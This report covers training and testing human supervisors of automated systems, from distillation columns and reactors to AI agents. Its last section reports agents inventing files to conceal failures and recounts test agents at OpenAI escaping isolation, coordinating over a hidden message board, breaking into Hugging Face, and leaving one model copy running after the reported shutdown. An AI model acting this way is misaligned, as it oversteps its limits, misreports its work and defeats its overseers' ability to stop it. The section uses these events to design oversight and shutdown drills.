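All these numbers describe behaviour in a simulator, but what matters is how operators handle failures on the real column. Real failures are the best evidence of that, but they are too rare to provide much of it quickly. If the plant has two a year and its operators handle all of them for two years, the same calculation as before gives a lower bound of 47 percent on their success rate, since 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47. To detect a fall in the error rate from 20 to 5 percent, the plant would need 73 failures before the new training and 73 after, which would take 73 years. Ten similar plants that shared their records would still need more than seven years.

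Incident records also leave out many important failures. An operator who notices a stuck gauge writes a report. If she misses it and the gauge frees itself an hour later, nobody writes one, so the records make operators look more watchful than they are. The plant can partly correct this by searching its stored data for periods when inflow and outflow differed for more than a few minutes and checking whether anyone responded. The search will also turn up many small, harmless events, which give the plant more cases to learn from.

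Even a few incidents can show that an exercise is bad. Practice sometimes makes people worse at the real task, which researchers call negative transfer. This could happen to the van supervisor who learned to wait for a warning. Pennings (2025), who studied negative transfer mainly in aviation, notes that there are only a few studies and that many took place in laboratories unlike real work. After each real failure, the plant should therefore check whether the operator did something that would have been right in the simulator but was wrong on the column. One clear case is enough reason to change the scenario.

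People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Some of the Dutch controllers said they had "played it safe" and paid less attention to efficiency. An operator in a simulator has good reason to check her meters constantly, because she expects trouble and nobody is waiting for the product. Her score therefore shows what she can do, which may be very different from what she does on a quiet night shift.

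The plant can estimate the gap by comparing the same behaviour in the simulator and on shift. If operators compare the flows every ten minutes in the simulator but every two hours on shift, a good simulator score is weak evidence of how they work on the night shift. The plant can trust the score more if the two rates are close, and more still if the operators who check most in the simulator also check most at work. The airport study similarly compared screeners' results on projected threats with results from covert tests using real objects. Operators should know that the plant keeps these logs and uses them to judge the training, because otherwise they will learn to open the readings just for the log.

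### A plan for 30 supervisors

This plan is for a plant with 30 supervisors, one simulator and no other plants to share results with. It tests whether new failure exercises work better than the usual course, in which the software either works or switches itself off.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| January | Choose the test failure and write down its correct response, deadline and necessary readings. Choose the share of evidence checked as the main measure. Start logging checks on ordinary shifts. |
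| February | Pair supervisors with similar experience and draw lots within each pair, which gives two groups of 15. |
| March | Give one group the failure exercises and the other the usual course, with equal simulator time. Neither group sees the test failure. |
| April to September | Keep any short drills the same for both groups. Continue the log. |
| October | Test all 30 within two weeks, before any refresher. Each run contains one hidden failure and four occasions to leave the software alone. The scorer does not know who had which course. |
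| Same visit | Ask what each supervisor knew in advance. Debrief her, then give the failure exercises to those who had the usual course. |
| November | Compare the groups on all seven measures, and compare checking in the simulator with checking on shift. |
| Every year after | Test on arrival with a new failure, and review every real incident and every unexplained disagreement in the stored data. |

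The plant should decide in January what it will do with each result. If all 15 supervisors given the new exercises notice the failure, the plant can claim a detection rate of at least 82 percent. If one misses it, the plant can claim at least 72 percent. If the process needs a rate above 82 percent, the plant has to add an automatic stop, because a test of 15 people cannot show that training is enough.

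If the new group checks clearly more of the evidence and does not interfere more often with correct actions, the plant should keep the exercises. If it checks more but also interferes more, the exercises need more cases in which the software is right. If the groups perform about the same, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, so the plant should look at how many supervisors missed the failure before deciding. If most of both groups missed it, rewriting the exercises or improving the display is more urgent than determining which course was slightly better.

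## What regulated industries require

The plant with 30 supervisors chose its own failures, test dates and standards, and the law gives it a lot of room to do so. If the column is in the United States and the site holds at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid, a process-safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992 probably applies. The rule requires employers to give operators refresher training at least every three years so that they understand and follow the current operating procedures. It doesn't require a simulator or specify any failures, so a classroom session on the shutdown procedure might be enough each time.

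Training rules are much more detailed for airlines and nuclear plants than for remote operators of ships and cars. The rules for remote operators are newer and mostly leave the details to the company.

### Airline pilots

Under the 2024 edition of the American aviation rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, about halfway between checks, take either another check or a simulator course. First officers need a check or simulator training every 12 months. Both must also have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

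The check consists largely of set manoeuvres, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots for less routine events, including a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. A pilot who fails the check can't fly for the airline until she passes one. But the examiner may retrain her during the check and let her repeat what went wrong, so a pass doesn't show that she could perform every manoeuvre when she arrived. Airlines can apply to run a different programme, which tests pilots in the "First Look" before any practice.

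In the European Union, airlines can replace most of the set checks with evidence-based training. Pilots do two simulator modules a year in a three-year programme. Each module begins with a realistic flight that the instructor uses to find weaknesses, and the rest is for training. The topics come from accident reports, flight data and training records. Some, including flying by hand and managing the automation, come up in every module, and others once a year or once in three years. A pilot the instructor judges not competent has to stop airline flying until further training fixes the problem.

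The European method is the better model for supervisors of autonomous systems because it tests people before training them and requires them to practise with the automation every time.

### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate American reactors, and its main rules for them are in Part 55 of its regulations. Every operator must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than two years, then start another. Operators must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test.

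Part 55 lists 27 operations and failures for operators to practise, on the plant or on a simulator. Twelve are due every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The other 15 are due every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction and a failure of the instruments that measure it. That schedule makes sense for people who run the reactor themselves, but a supervisor whose main job is to catch the automation's mistakes would need to practise control-system and instrument failures more often than the yearly items. Not every plant has to follow the list, because the NRC may approve a programme that the plant has derived from an analysis of the operators' work.

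A nuclear plant's simulator has to respond to the operator as the real plant would, both in normal running and in accidents. The plant must test the simulator throughout the simulator's life, correct any discrepancies, and show the NRC the test failures it hasn't yet corrected. A company with driverless vans could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

Part 55 also requires operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers, before she can work alone. This updates her knowledge of the plant as well as restoring her skill. But the quarterly requirement is based on shifts worked, so if software ran the reactor, she could meet it by monitoring for 56 hours without ever having to intervene.

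If an operator doesn't meet the requalification requirements, the NRC may demand extra training and proof of completion before she returns to duty.

### Reactors that don't rely on their operators

The NRC finished Part 53, a separate framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the rule was due for publication on 3 April and would take effect 30 days later.

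Part 53 has lighter rules for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". According to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must meet the safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation". The analysis that shows the plant is safe must not depend on people acting to mitigate an accident. Of the regulated workplaces covered here, these facilities are the closest to fully autonomous systems.

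These plants still have operators who must train. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires initial and continuing training, practice at the controls of the plant or a simulator, and repeat examinations. It doesn't set an interval, so the plant proposes an "appropriate periodicity", which the NRC must approve. The plant must also run a programme that keeps operators proficient and familiar with the state of the plant, and plan how they will regain proficiency if they lose it.

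Part 53 is stricter than Part 55 about failed examinations. An operator who fails or doesn't complete the repeat examination must come off duty until she has done any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The examinations must also be "valid and reliable", which is a hard standard for a simulator test to meet, given how often the two instructors of the Dutch combat lifesavers disagreed.

The older rules may change soon. A 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, last updated in March 2026, lists a rule on licensing and oversight that would amend Part 55, among others, and gives June as the planned date for the proposal. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave 23 November 2026 as the planned date of the final version. The NRC is also revising its guide to training simulators,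 though plants would generally not have to follow the new version, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators*.

### Remote operators of ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but it isn't mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (gCaptain).

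Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. They should also be able to interpret what the system reports, verify its decisions and override it.

Its chapter on training is much vaguer. It says remote operators should meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers, have extra training and an evaluation in remote operation, and get to know the particular ship and its emergency duties. Crew on board and remote operators should hold joint drills for emergencies and system failures. But the chapter doesn't mention a simulator, set an interval between exercises, name any particular failure, or say what should happen to an operator who fails the evaluation.

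One clause could speed up the loss of skill by letting national authorities count remote work as sea service when a seafarer renews her certificate. An operator who has only watched ships steer themselves could remain certified to steer one, unless the authority also tests her.

The code does better on the conditions for taking over. Before taking over, an operator should get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, and the override should be simple and independent of the system it controls. If a remote centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authority may have to review the centre's approval. This is sensible because the captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed about three minutes to take over one ship.

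### Remote assistants of driverless cars

When a driverless car can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or approve a route around an obstacle. The car usually continues to drive itself, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers it from a distance.

In 2025, California's rules for testing cars without a driver required each manufacturer to run a training programme for its remote operators and certify that each operator had enough training to do the job safely. The manufacturer decided how much training was enough. The state proposed revising the rules in April 2025.

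A 2021 German law requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor" who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off from outside. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works and in the supervisor's tasks. The vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without the supervisor's help.

### The rules side by side

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the armed forces must train commanders and operators to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and must review that training periodically.

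| Who must train | On what | How often | Which failures | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captains | Mostly flight simulators | Check every 12 months, with a check or simulator course in between | Set manoeuvres, plus stalls, unreliable airspeed and others | No airline flying until she passes |
| EU airline pilots in evidence-based training | Flight simulators | Two modules a year | Topics drawn from accident, flight and training data | No airline flying until she is competent |
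| US reactor operators (Part 55) | A simulator matched to the plant, or an approved alternative | Operating test every year, in a programme of at most two years | 27 operations and failures, or an approved alternative | NRC may require retraining before she returns |
| US operators of self-reliant reactors (Part 53) | The plant or a simulator faithful enough for the job | An interval the plant proposes and the NRC approves | Whatever the analysis of the job shows | Off duty until she passes a retake |
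| Remote operators of ships (not mandatory) | Not specified | Not specified | Emergencies and system failures in general | Not specified |
| Remote operators of test cars in California (2025) | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| US operators of autonomous weapons (2023) | Not specified, but in realistic conditions | Not specified | The limits of the weapon's autonomy | Not specified |

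### Why the rules differ

Three facts about the systems explain much of the table: how quickly a failure does harm, whether the system can simply stop, and how much the safety case relies on a person. A safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run.

An engine failure on take-off leaves an airliner's crew only seconds to respond, the aircraft can't stop in the air, and its designers rely on the pilots to land it. These conditions probably explain why pilots have the most frequent compulsory checks and a list of exact manoeuvres.

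A reactor can stop its chain reaction automatically within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat that must be removed for days. Operators of older plants do part of that work, so Part 55 requires them to practise every year how to respond to losses of coolant, power and feedwater. The same failures leave operators much less to do in a plant that cools itself without human help, so the NRC can let the company running it propose how often they practise.

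A driverless car can usually stop by itself. Where stopping is safe, the remote assistant affects only how long the passengers wait, so light rules are reasonable. The rules should be stricter for the few situations in which stopping makes things worse, such as on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine, because the car's safety then depends on the assistant.

Ships are an exception to the pattern. Under the code, every autonomous ship should have planned fallback states, which it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. This reduces the burden on the operator, but she should still be ready to take over at any time. A safety case that relies on a person this much ought to include an interval and a test. The most likely reason for the gap is that there are still few autonomous cargo ships to learn from. Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* notes that authorities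 may for now apply the existing seafarers' standards to remote centres.

Untrained people can still cause harm in a plant that relies little on them. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators throttled it because they wrongly believed the system was too full of water. The reactor core partly melted. Even if a reactor's safety doesn't depend on human action, its safety analysis still has to cover the effects of wrong actions. Operators of these reactors therefore also need to practice leaving the plant alone.

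### What the Patriot crews had practised

Weapons act so fast that crews have little time to question them, and crews may train to be fast rather than critical. In automatic mode, the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, identifies a threat and fires unless somebody stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies the target and a person decides whether to fire.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot missile system in the Iraq war of 2003. In two of them, the system misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve each shot, but this did not prevent the mistake because the person accepted the label on the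 screen.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the US Army, argues that routine drills don't teach people to question the system. Drills teach a crew to carry out the steps of an engagement quickly and in the right order. If the system's labels are correct every time, the crew never practises rejecting one. The Berlin experiments support his argument, since people who had seen only correct diagnoses were the most likely to accept a wrong one.

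Kahn and colleagues report the same criticism, that the training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". But they also mention other causes, including Army guidance from 2002 that made the automatic mode the default and the system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. A 2005 Defense Science Board review also found fault with the displays, the software and the operating rules. Better exercises might have helped the crews, but these incidents don't show how much.

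For contrast, Kahn and colleagues describe Aegis, a very similar system on US Navy ships. The Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors work to identify each aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment that tells friend from foe may be faulty, and advises sending as many air units as possible to the unidentified contact.

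The contrast is clear in staffing and doctrine but weaker in training. The same manual calls for sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which sounds much like a drill. It also instructs them that if time is short and the correct signal doesn't come, they should assume a contact is an enemy. That teaches them to doubt the equipment but still to act on a missing signal.

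The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack, reported a descending military one. Critical supervisors have to use the system's data to check their own beliefs, as well as questioning the data.

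The manual dates from three years after the disaster, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues also don't compare how often Patriot and Aegis crews made mistakes. Their case studies are therefore good evidence that both kinds of error happen, but not that the Navy's training is better.

Directive 3000.09 addresses part of Hawley's criticism by requiring training in the weapon's limits under realistic conditions. But it doesn't require exercises in which the weapon makes errors, so a unit could comply by giving a lecture on the limits and then returning to its drills.

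### Where the numbers come from

None of these rules comes with experimental evidence for its interval. The intervals follow custom and are round calendar units, such as a quarter, a year or two years, which suit rosters and budgets. The retention experiments don't support any particular interval either, because their results differ so widely.

Yearly training sessions are enough only if skills fade slowly. With steady forgetting and the earlier example's figures (95 percent success after practice and an 80 percent minimum), the skill must take about four years to fade by half. A two-year cycle requires a half-life of about eight years. Simple handling skills might last that long, but it would be rash to assume that diagnostic skills do.

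Airlines have kept roughly this schedule for decades with a very good safety record, so the custom can't be disastrous. But their record doesn't show whether checks every nine months would work as well or checks every three months would work better.

The content of the exercises has a firmer basis than the intervals, though accidents have shaped it more than experiments have. In February 2009, an airliner stalled near Buffalo, New York, after the captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and 50 people died. The following year, Congress ordered better training in stalls and loss of control, which led to the requirements in force since 2019. An accident is good evidence that pilots can fail in this way, but not that a particular exercise prevents it. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied handled stalls well only when the stalls came in the familiar form.

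The rule that introduced Part 55's requirement for a simulation facility took effect in May 1987, according to an NRC record of staff meetings that spring. Part 55's list of failures reasonably focuses on engineering problems in water-cooled reactors. Trainers can use it to choose which failure to stage, but it doesn't explain how to keep operators from predicting that failure.

European evidence-based training comes closest to being based on evidence, because data from real flights determine which topics pilots practise and how often. But the data don't determine the number of sessions, which remains at two modules a year, the same frequency as the six-monthly checks they replaced.

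The newer rules offer a chance to base these intervals on evidence. If self-reliant reactors choose different intervals, the NRC could compare how well their operators perform when they arrive for each examination. The IMO has begun an "experience-building phase" for autonomous ships and plans to work out the details in December 2026. Shipping companies could test remote operators at different intervals during that phase, so that the mandatory code can be based on the results.

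Until then, a plant that copies a training interval from another industry should check what people there do between sessions. Airline pilots fly several times a week and reactor operators work regular shifts at the controls, so they need the simulator only for skills the job doesn't exercise. The operator at the column gets no such practice, so a yearly session would do much less to maintain her skills than it does for a pilot's.

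The plant can borrow other parts of these rules with more confidence. It can record every difference between the simulator and the column, as nuclear plants do. An operator who misses the stuck gauge in October could work alongside a colleague until she has retrained and passed a different version. Since one run is a poor measure of one person, the plant should treat the result as a reason for more practice rather than a mark against her.

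## Exercises for people who supervise AI agents

The operator at the column watches one process. Engineers have listed many of its likely failures, and she can run it by hand. People who supervise AI agents often have none of these advantages. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a company has 200 agents that maintain its payment software overnight. In the morning, one reviewer has 900 changes to check, each with a fluent explanation of why it is safe.

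### What carries over from the control room

Much of the advice for control rooms still applies. The reviewer's exercises need to include both unpredictable failures and correct changes that look odd. Failures that cause damage within seconds still need an automatic stop.

The failures are harder to list, however. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work out their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. A scenario writer has to rely on recorded incidents and on broad kinds of failure, such as going beyond the task or reporting work the agent hasn't done.

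The evidence is also less reliable, because an agent can argue persuasively for a wrong conclusion, whereas a stuck gauge only shows a wrong number. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or presenting unsupported results. The reviewer therefore needs evidence the agent didn't produce, such as a log it can't edit or a test somebody else wrote.

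Finally, she can't take over, because no one person can do the work of 200 agents. She can only stop them and keep the old version of the software running.

People who supervise AI agents need to practise five things. They have to notice when an agent does something outside its task, such as opening customer records while correcting a spelling mistake, and check its claims against independent evidence. If something is wrong, they have to stop the agent and every copy doing the same work, then contain the damage by cancelling the agent's passwords and reversing its changes. They also have to report what they saw to people who can stop more than they can.

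### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to do it well. An agent keeps asking for approval, and most of its requests are harmless, so people start approving them without reading closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad request.

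This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its most relevant evidence is a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the other evidence comes from personal accounts and from people who used chatbots, for example to write essays. The paper's argument fits what happened to pilots and doctors, but the paper doesn't show how much skill people lose by supervising agents for a year.

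Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that a distillation column doesn't pose. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may push agents' reports further in that direction, making mistakes harder for the next supervisor to spot. The paper presents this loop as possible, not as something anybody has observed.

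One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

Several of their remedies are exercises. The company can plant known errors in the agents' work, as long as it removes them before they can do harm. If a reviewer misses one, the company can give them a break, a different task or more training. Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, and regularly do some of the work without AI. The company can also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and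 that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing better.

### How much checking ability to keep in reserve

The company probably also uses an automated checker to look for errors in the agents' changes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens when such a checker fails and people have to find the errors without it.

In their model, a company decides in each period how much to spend on practice and training. Its reviewers lose 15 percent of their expertise per period unless they practise or train. More expertise means fewer missed errors, but it makes less difference while a good checker is catching most of them anyway. A company with a better checker therefore spends less on its reviewers. This is the result of three simulations, each of which starts after the checker has worked for a long time:

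| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker catches almost everything until the checker fails. After that, it catches little more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would catch. It starts rebuilding at once but needs about ten periods to come close to the other companies.

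Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the table shows how such a decline could happen, not how large it is in real companies. The company in the model bears the full cost of every missed error, so it isn't careless. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the worst. Buying a worse checker to keep people sharp would therefore be a mistake if errors arrive at a steady rate. But the average is misleading if errors are more common when the checker is down, as when one software update disables the checker and introduces new errors.

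The company can protect itself by setting a minimum share of errors that people must catch alone. In the simulation, a 50 percent minimum raises the company's costs by about 15 percent with the best checker and doesn't raise them with the other two.

### A worked case

To set such a minimum, the company first has to measure what its reviewers can do without the checker. The model uses a standard measure of how well people tell errors from sound work, called d′ ("d-prime"):

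d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound changes wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. Squaring d′ is useful because the squares for independent sources of evidence, such as a reviewer and a checker, can be added.

Suppose the reviewers work without the checker on 100 changes with planted errors and 100 sound ones. They catch 50 of the errors and wrongly flag five of the sound changes. Their d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645, and its square is 2.71. Untrained people would have a squared d′ of 0.25, so the reviewers' expertise accounts for the remaining 2.46.

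The company wants the reviewers to catch 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate. That takes a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.927, whose square is 8.56. Subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people have leaves a requirement of 8.31, about 3.4 times the reviewers' present expertise.

Even 8.31 is enough only on the first day. In a separate example, Gan and Gan assume that 10 percent of expertise fades each period and that new training takes four periods to help. If a period is a month, the reviewers need 8.31 / 0.9³, or about 11.4, when the checker fails to still have 8.31 three months later. Putting the two examples together gives these detection rates:

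| Months since the checker failed | Starting with 8.31 | Starting with 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 90.0% |

Retraining that starts only after the checker fails won't help during these months. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that reviewers learn nothing from looking for errors during the failure. The company also needs a smaller reserve if training already under way will finish in time.

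The company can also reduce the expertise its reviewers need by accepting more false alarms. If reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag 20 percent of sound changes instead of 5 percent, the expertise they need to reach the 90 percent target falls from 8.31 to 4.26. The company would release changes more slowly during the failure, but this is much cheaper than doubling its reviewers' expertise. An exercise should therefore include the switch to this stricter reviewing.

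A test with 200 changes can show that the reviewers are far below the target. But its standard error on the squared score is about 0.8, so it can't detect the loss of a single month. To detect that, the company needs longer intervals, more changes or the combined results of several reviewers.

The same test can reveal automation bias. Suppose the checker alone has a squared score of 6.25, but the reviewers' score rises by only 4 when they use it. Either the checker mostly finds errors they would have found anyway, or they are using its reports poorly, for example by deferring to it on cases they could judge better themselves.

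### Assistance designed to teach

The company in the model cuts practice because it reduces output. The company could keep more of both practice and output if people learned while a machine helped them. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half learned to race around a track and half to park between two cars.

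For each task, the researchers divided people into three groups of ten. One group practised alone. Another shared control with a computer that supplied 80 percent of the steering and speed commands. The third practised with a computer that guided them towards positions where they had the most to learn. The researchers estimated how much there was to learn in a given position from how much better novices did in it with help than without. Everyone then drove without help.

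On the track, the third group's lap times improved about five times as much as those of the group with ordinary assistance. People who practised alone improved even more, but had more than twice as many collisions while practising. In the parking task, the new assistance helped most when people started from an angle they hadn't practised.

Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce skill loss, but they tested whether beginners learned more in about an hour. They didn't test the participants weeks later, and none of the participants had an existing skill to lose. The method also depends on sharing control, which a supervisor of fully autonomous agents doesn't do. It might still help in a simulator, where a program could choose cases that a reviewer can solve with a hint but not alone. Srivastava and colleagues suggest using the method for AI-assisted coding, but haven't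 tried it.

### What people saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three people to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

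METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded. The following account comes from OpenAI's own technical report, published in August:

| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to a hacking test that used a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
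| 5 July | A shared software server had failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline and closed the known gaps, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had taken place on 11–13 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
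| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model turned up after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July and shut down the extra version on 29 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though they are easier to recognise in hindsight.

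On 27 June, the responders had found the message board and knew that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. They may have found it hard to see this as an emergency, because agents are expected to hack during a hacking test. Their mistake was to let the run continue without confirming that the agents were still within the limits of the test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents responsible came from tests that started later. But stopping it and investigating might have prevented those tests from starting.

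Reporting also failed. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but after the server failure in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that it existed or why it mattered.

The table also shows that stopping agents takes more than one action. On-call staff gave advice about a single run, responders took a server offline and later blocked a whole test, and the company then had to find every version of the model. The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI now plans to spell out who may pause or end an activity, which suggests that authority was not clear enough before.

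OpenAI has also adopted a new rule that sends the most serious alerts to staff at any hour and allows responders to end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come about five hours earlier. OpenAI says its current monitoring would also have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

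The rule is good because it makes pausing the default when people are unsure. It is still hard to follow for a responder who has to stop expensive research at three in the morning on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's plan of action lists new tools, alerts and responsibilities, but no exercises in which staff practice using them.

### An exercise based on the incident

Supervisors commonly rehearse an incident in two ways. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through an imagined emergency using printed logs and messages. This can train them to decide and report, but it can't show whether the stop command works. In a shutdown drill, they stop programs that are actually running, which can be harmless ones on a copy of the real system.

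The following exercise combines the two. It is invented, but most of its events resemble those at OpenAI. Two pairs of responders take part, and the second pair receives only the first pair's written report.

| Minute | What they learn | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first pair gets an alert that agents in a hacking test are scanning internal machines | Compare these machines with the list the test permits |
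| 15 | Logs show that the agents leave each other notes on a shared server | Pause the test by minute 30 unless they can prove it is within its limits |
| 45 | Their shift ends | Write a report that mentions the notes and names other tests that use the server |
| 60 | The second pair learns that the server has failed during another test and has an unknown administrator | Take it offline, pause every test that uses it and tell the head of security about the notes |
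| 90 | A manager wants to restart the tests because engineers have rebuilt the server | Refuse until somebody has shown that agents can't leave notes on it |
| 120 | Another company announces a break-in | Search their own outgoing traffic and contact the company at once if anything matches |
| 150 | The director orders them to shut the model down everywhere | Find and stop all 12 copies, then confirm from an independent record that none is running |

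The last step is the shutdown drill. The trainer gives one of the copies an unfamiliar name and leaves it off the main list. A pair fails if it stops only 11 of the 12 copies, because the remaining copy can continue the attack.

The laboratory also needs a version in which nothing is wrong. The agents scan only permitted machines and exchange notes through an approved tool. The first pair may pause the test while they check, but they should restart it within the hour. A short, unnecessary pause does little harm in a laboratory, but if the agents were processing payments, it could harm customers, and the trainer should count it as an error.

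The trainer records how many minutes passed before the first pause, whether the report mentioned the notes, how many copies the second pair stopped, and whether anyone ended a harmless test. Without these measurements, a tabletop exercise produces discussion and a list of lessons, but no evidence that participants would act differently next time. Laboratories have few on-call responders, so they should pool their results, as small plants can.

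### What the EU AI Act requires

Gan and Gan summarise Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

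These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could manage without an automated check. A company could therefore train its reviewers once and never test them again. Regular unaided tests would be much better evidence of competence than a certificate from that first course. Exercises should also test whether supervisors have the authority the Act requires, because a trained supervisor who has to wait for a manager's permission may act too late.

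### Can people keep up?

A serious objection to all these exercises is that people can't keep up with the agents. The 70,000 messages and files appeared over about five days, or roughly nine a minute around the clock. METR's investigators later had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If experts can't read everything afterwards, a supervisor certainly can't read it live. A company that runs the exercises anyway may convince itself that its agents are under control.

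The objection is right about reviewing every action. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can break down when there is too little time to react. But the paper argues that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A supervisor who can't follow 1,200 agents may still be able to decide whether the test continues. At OpenAI, responders had enough information to make that decision on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

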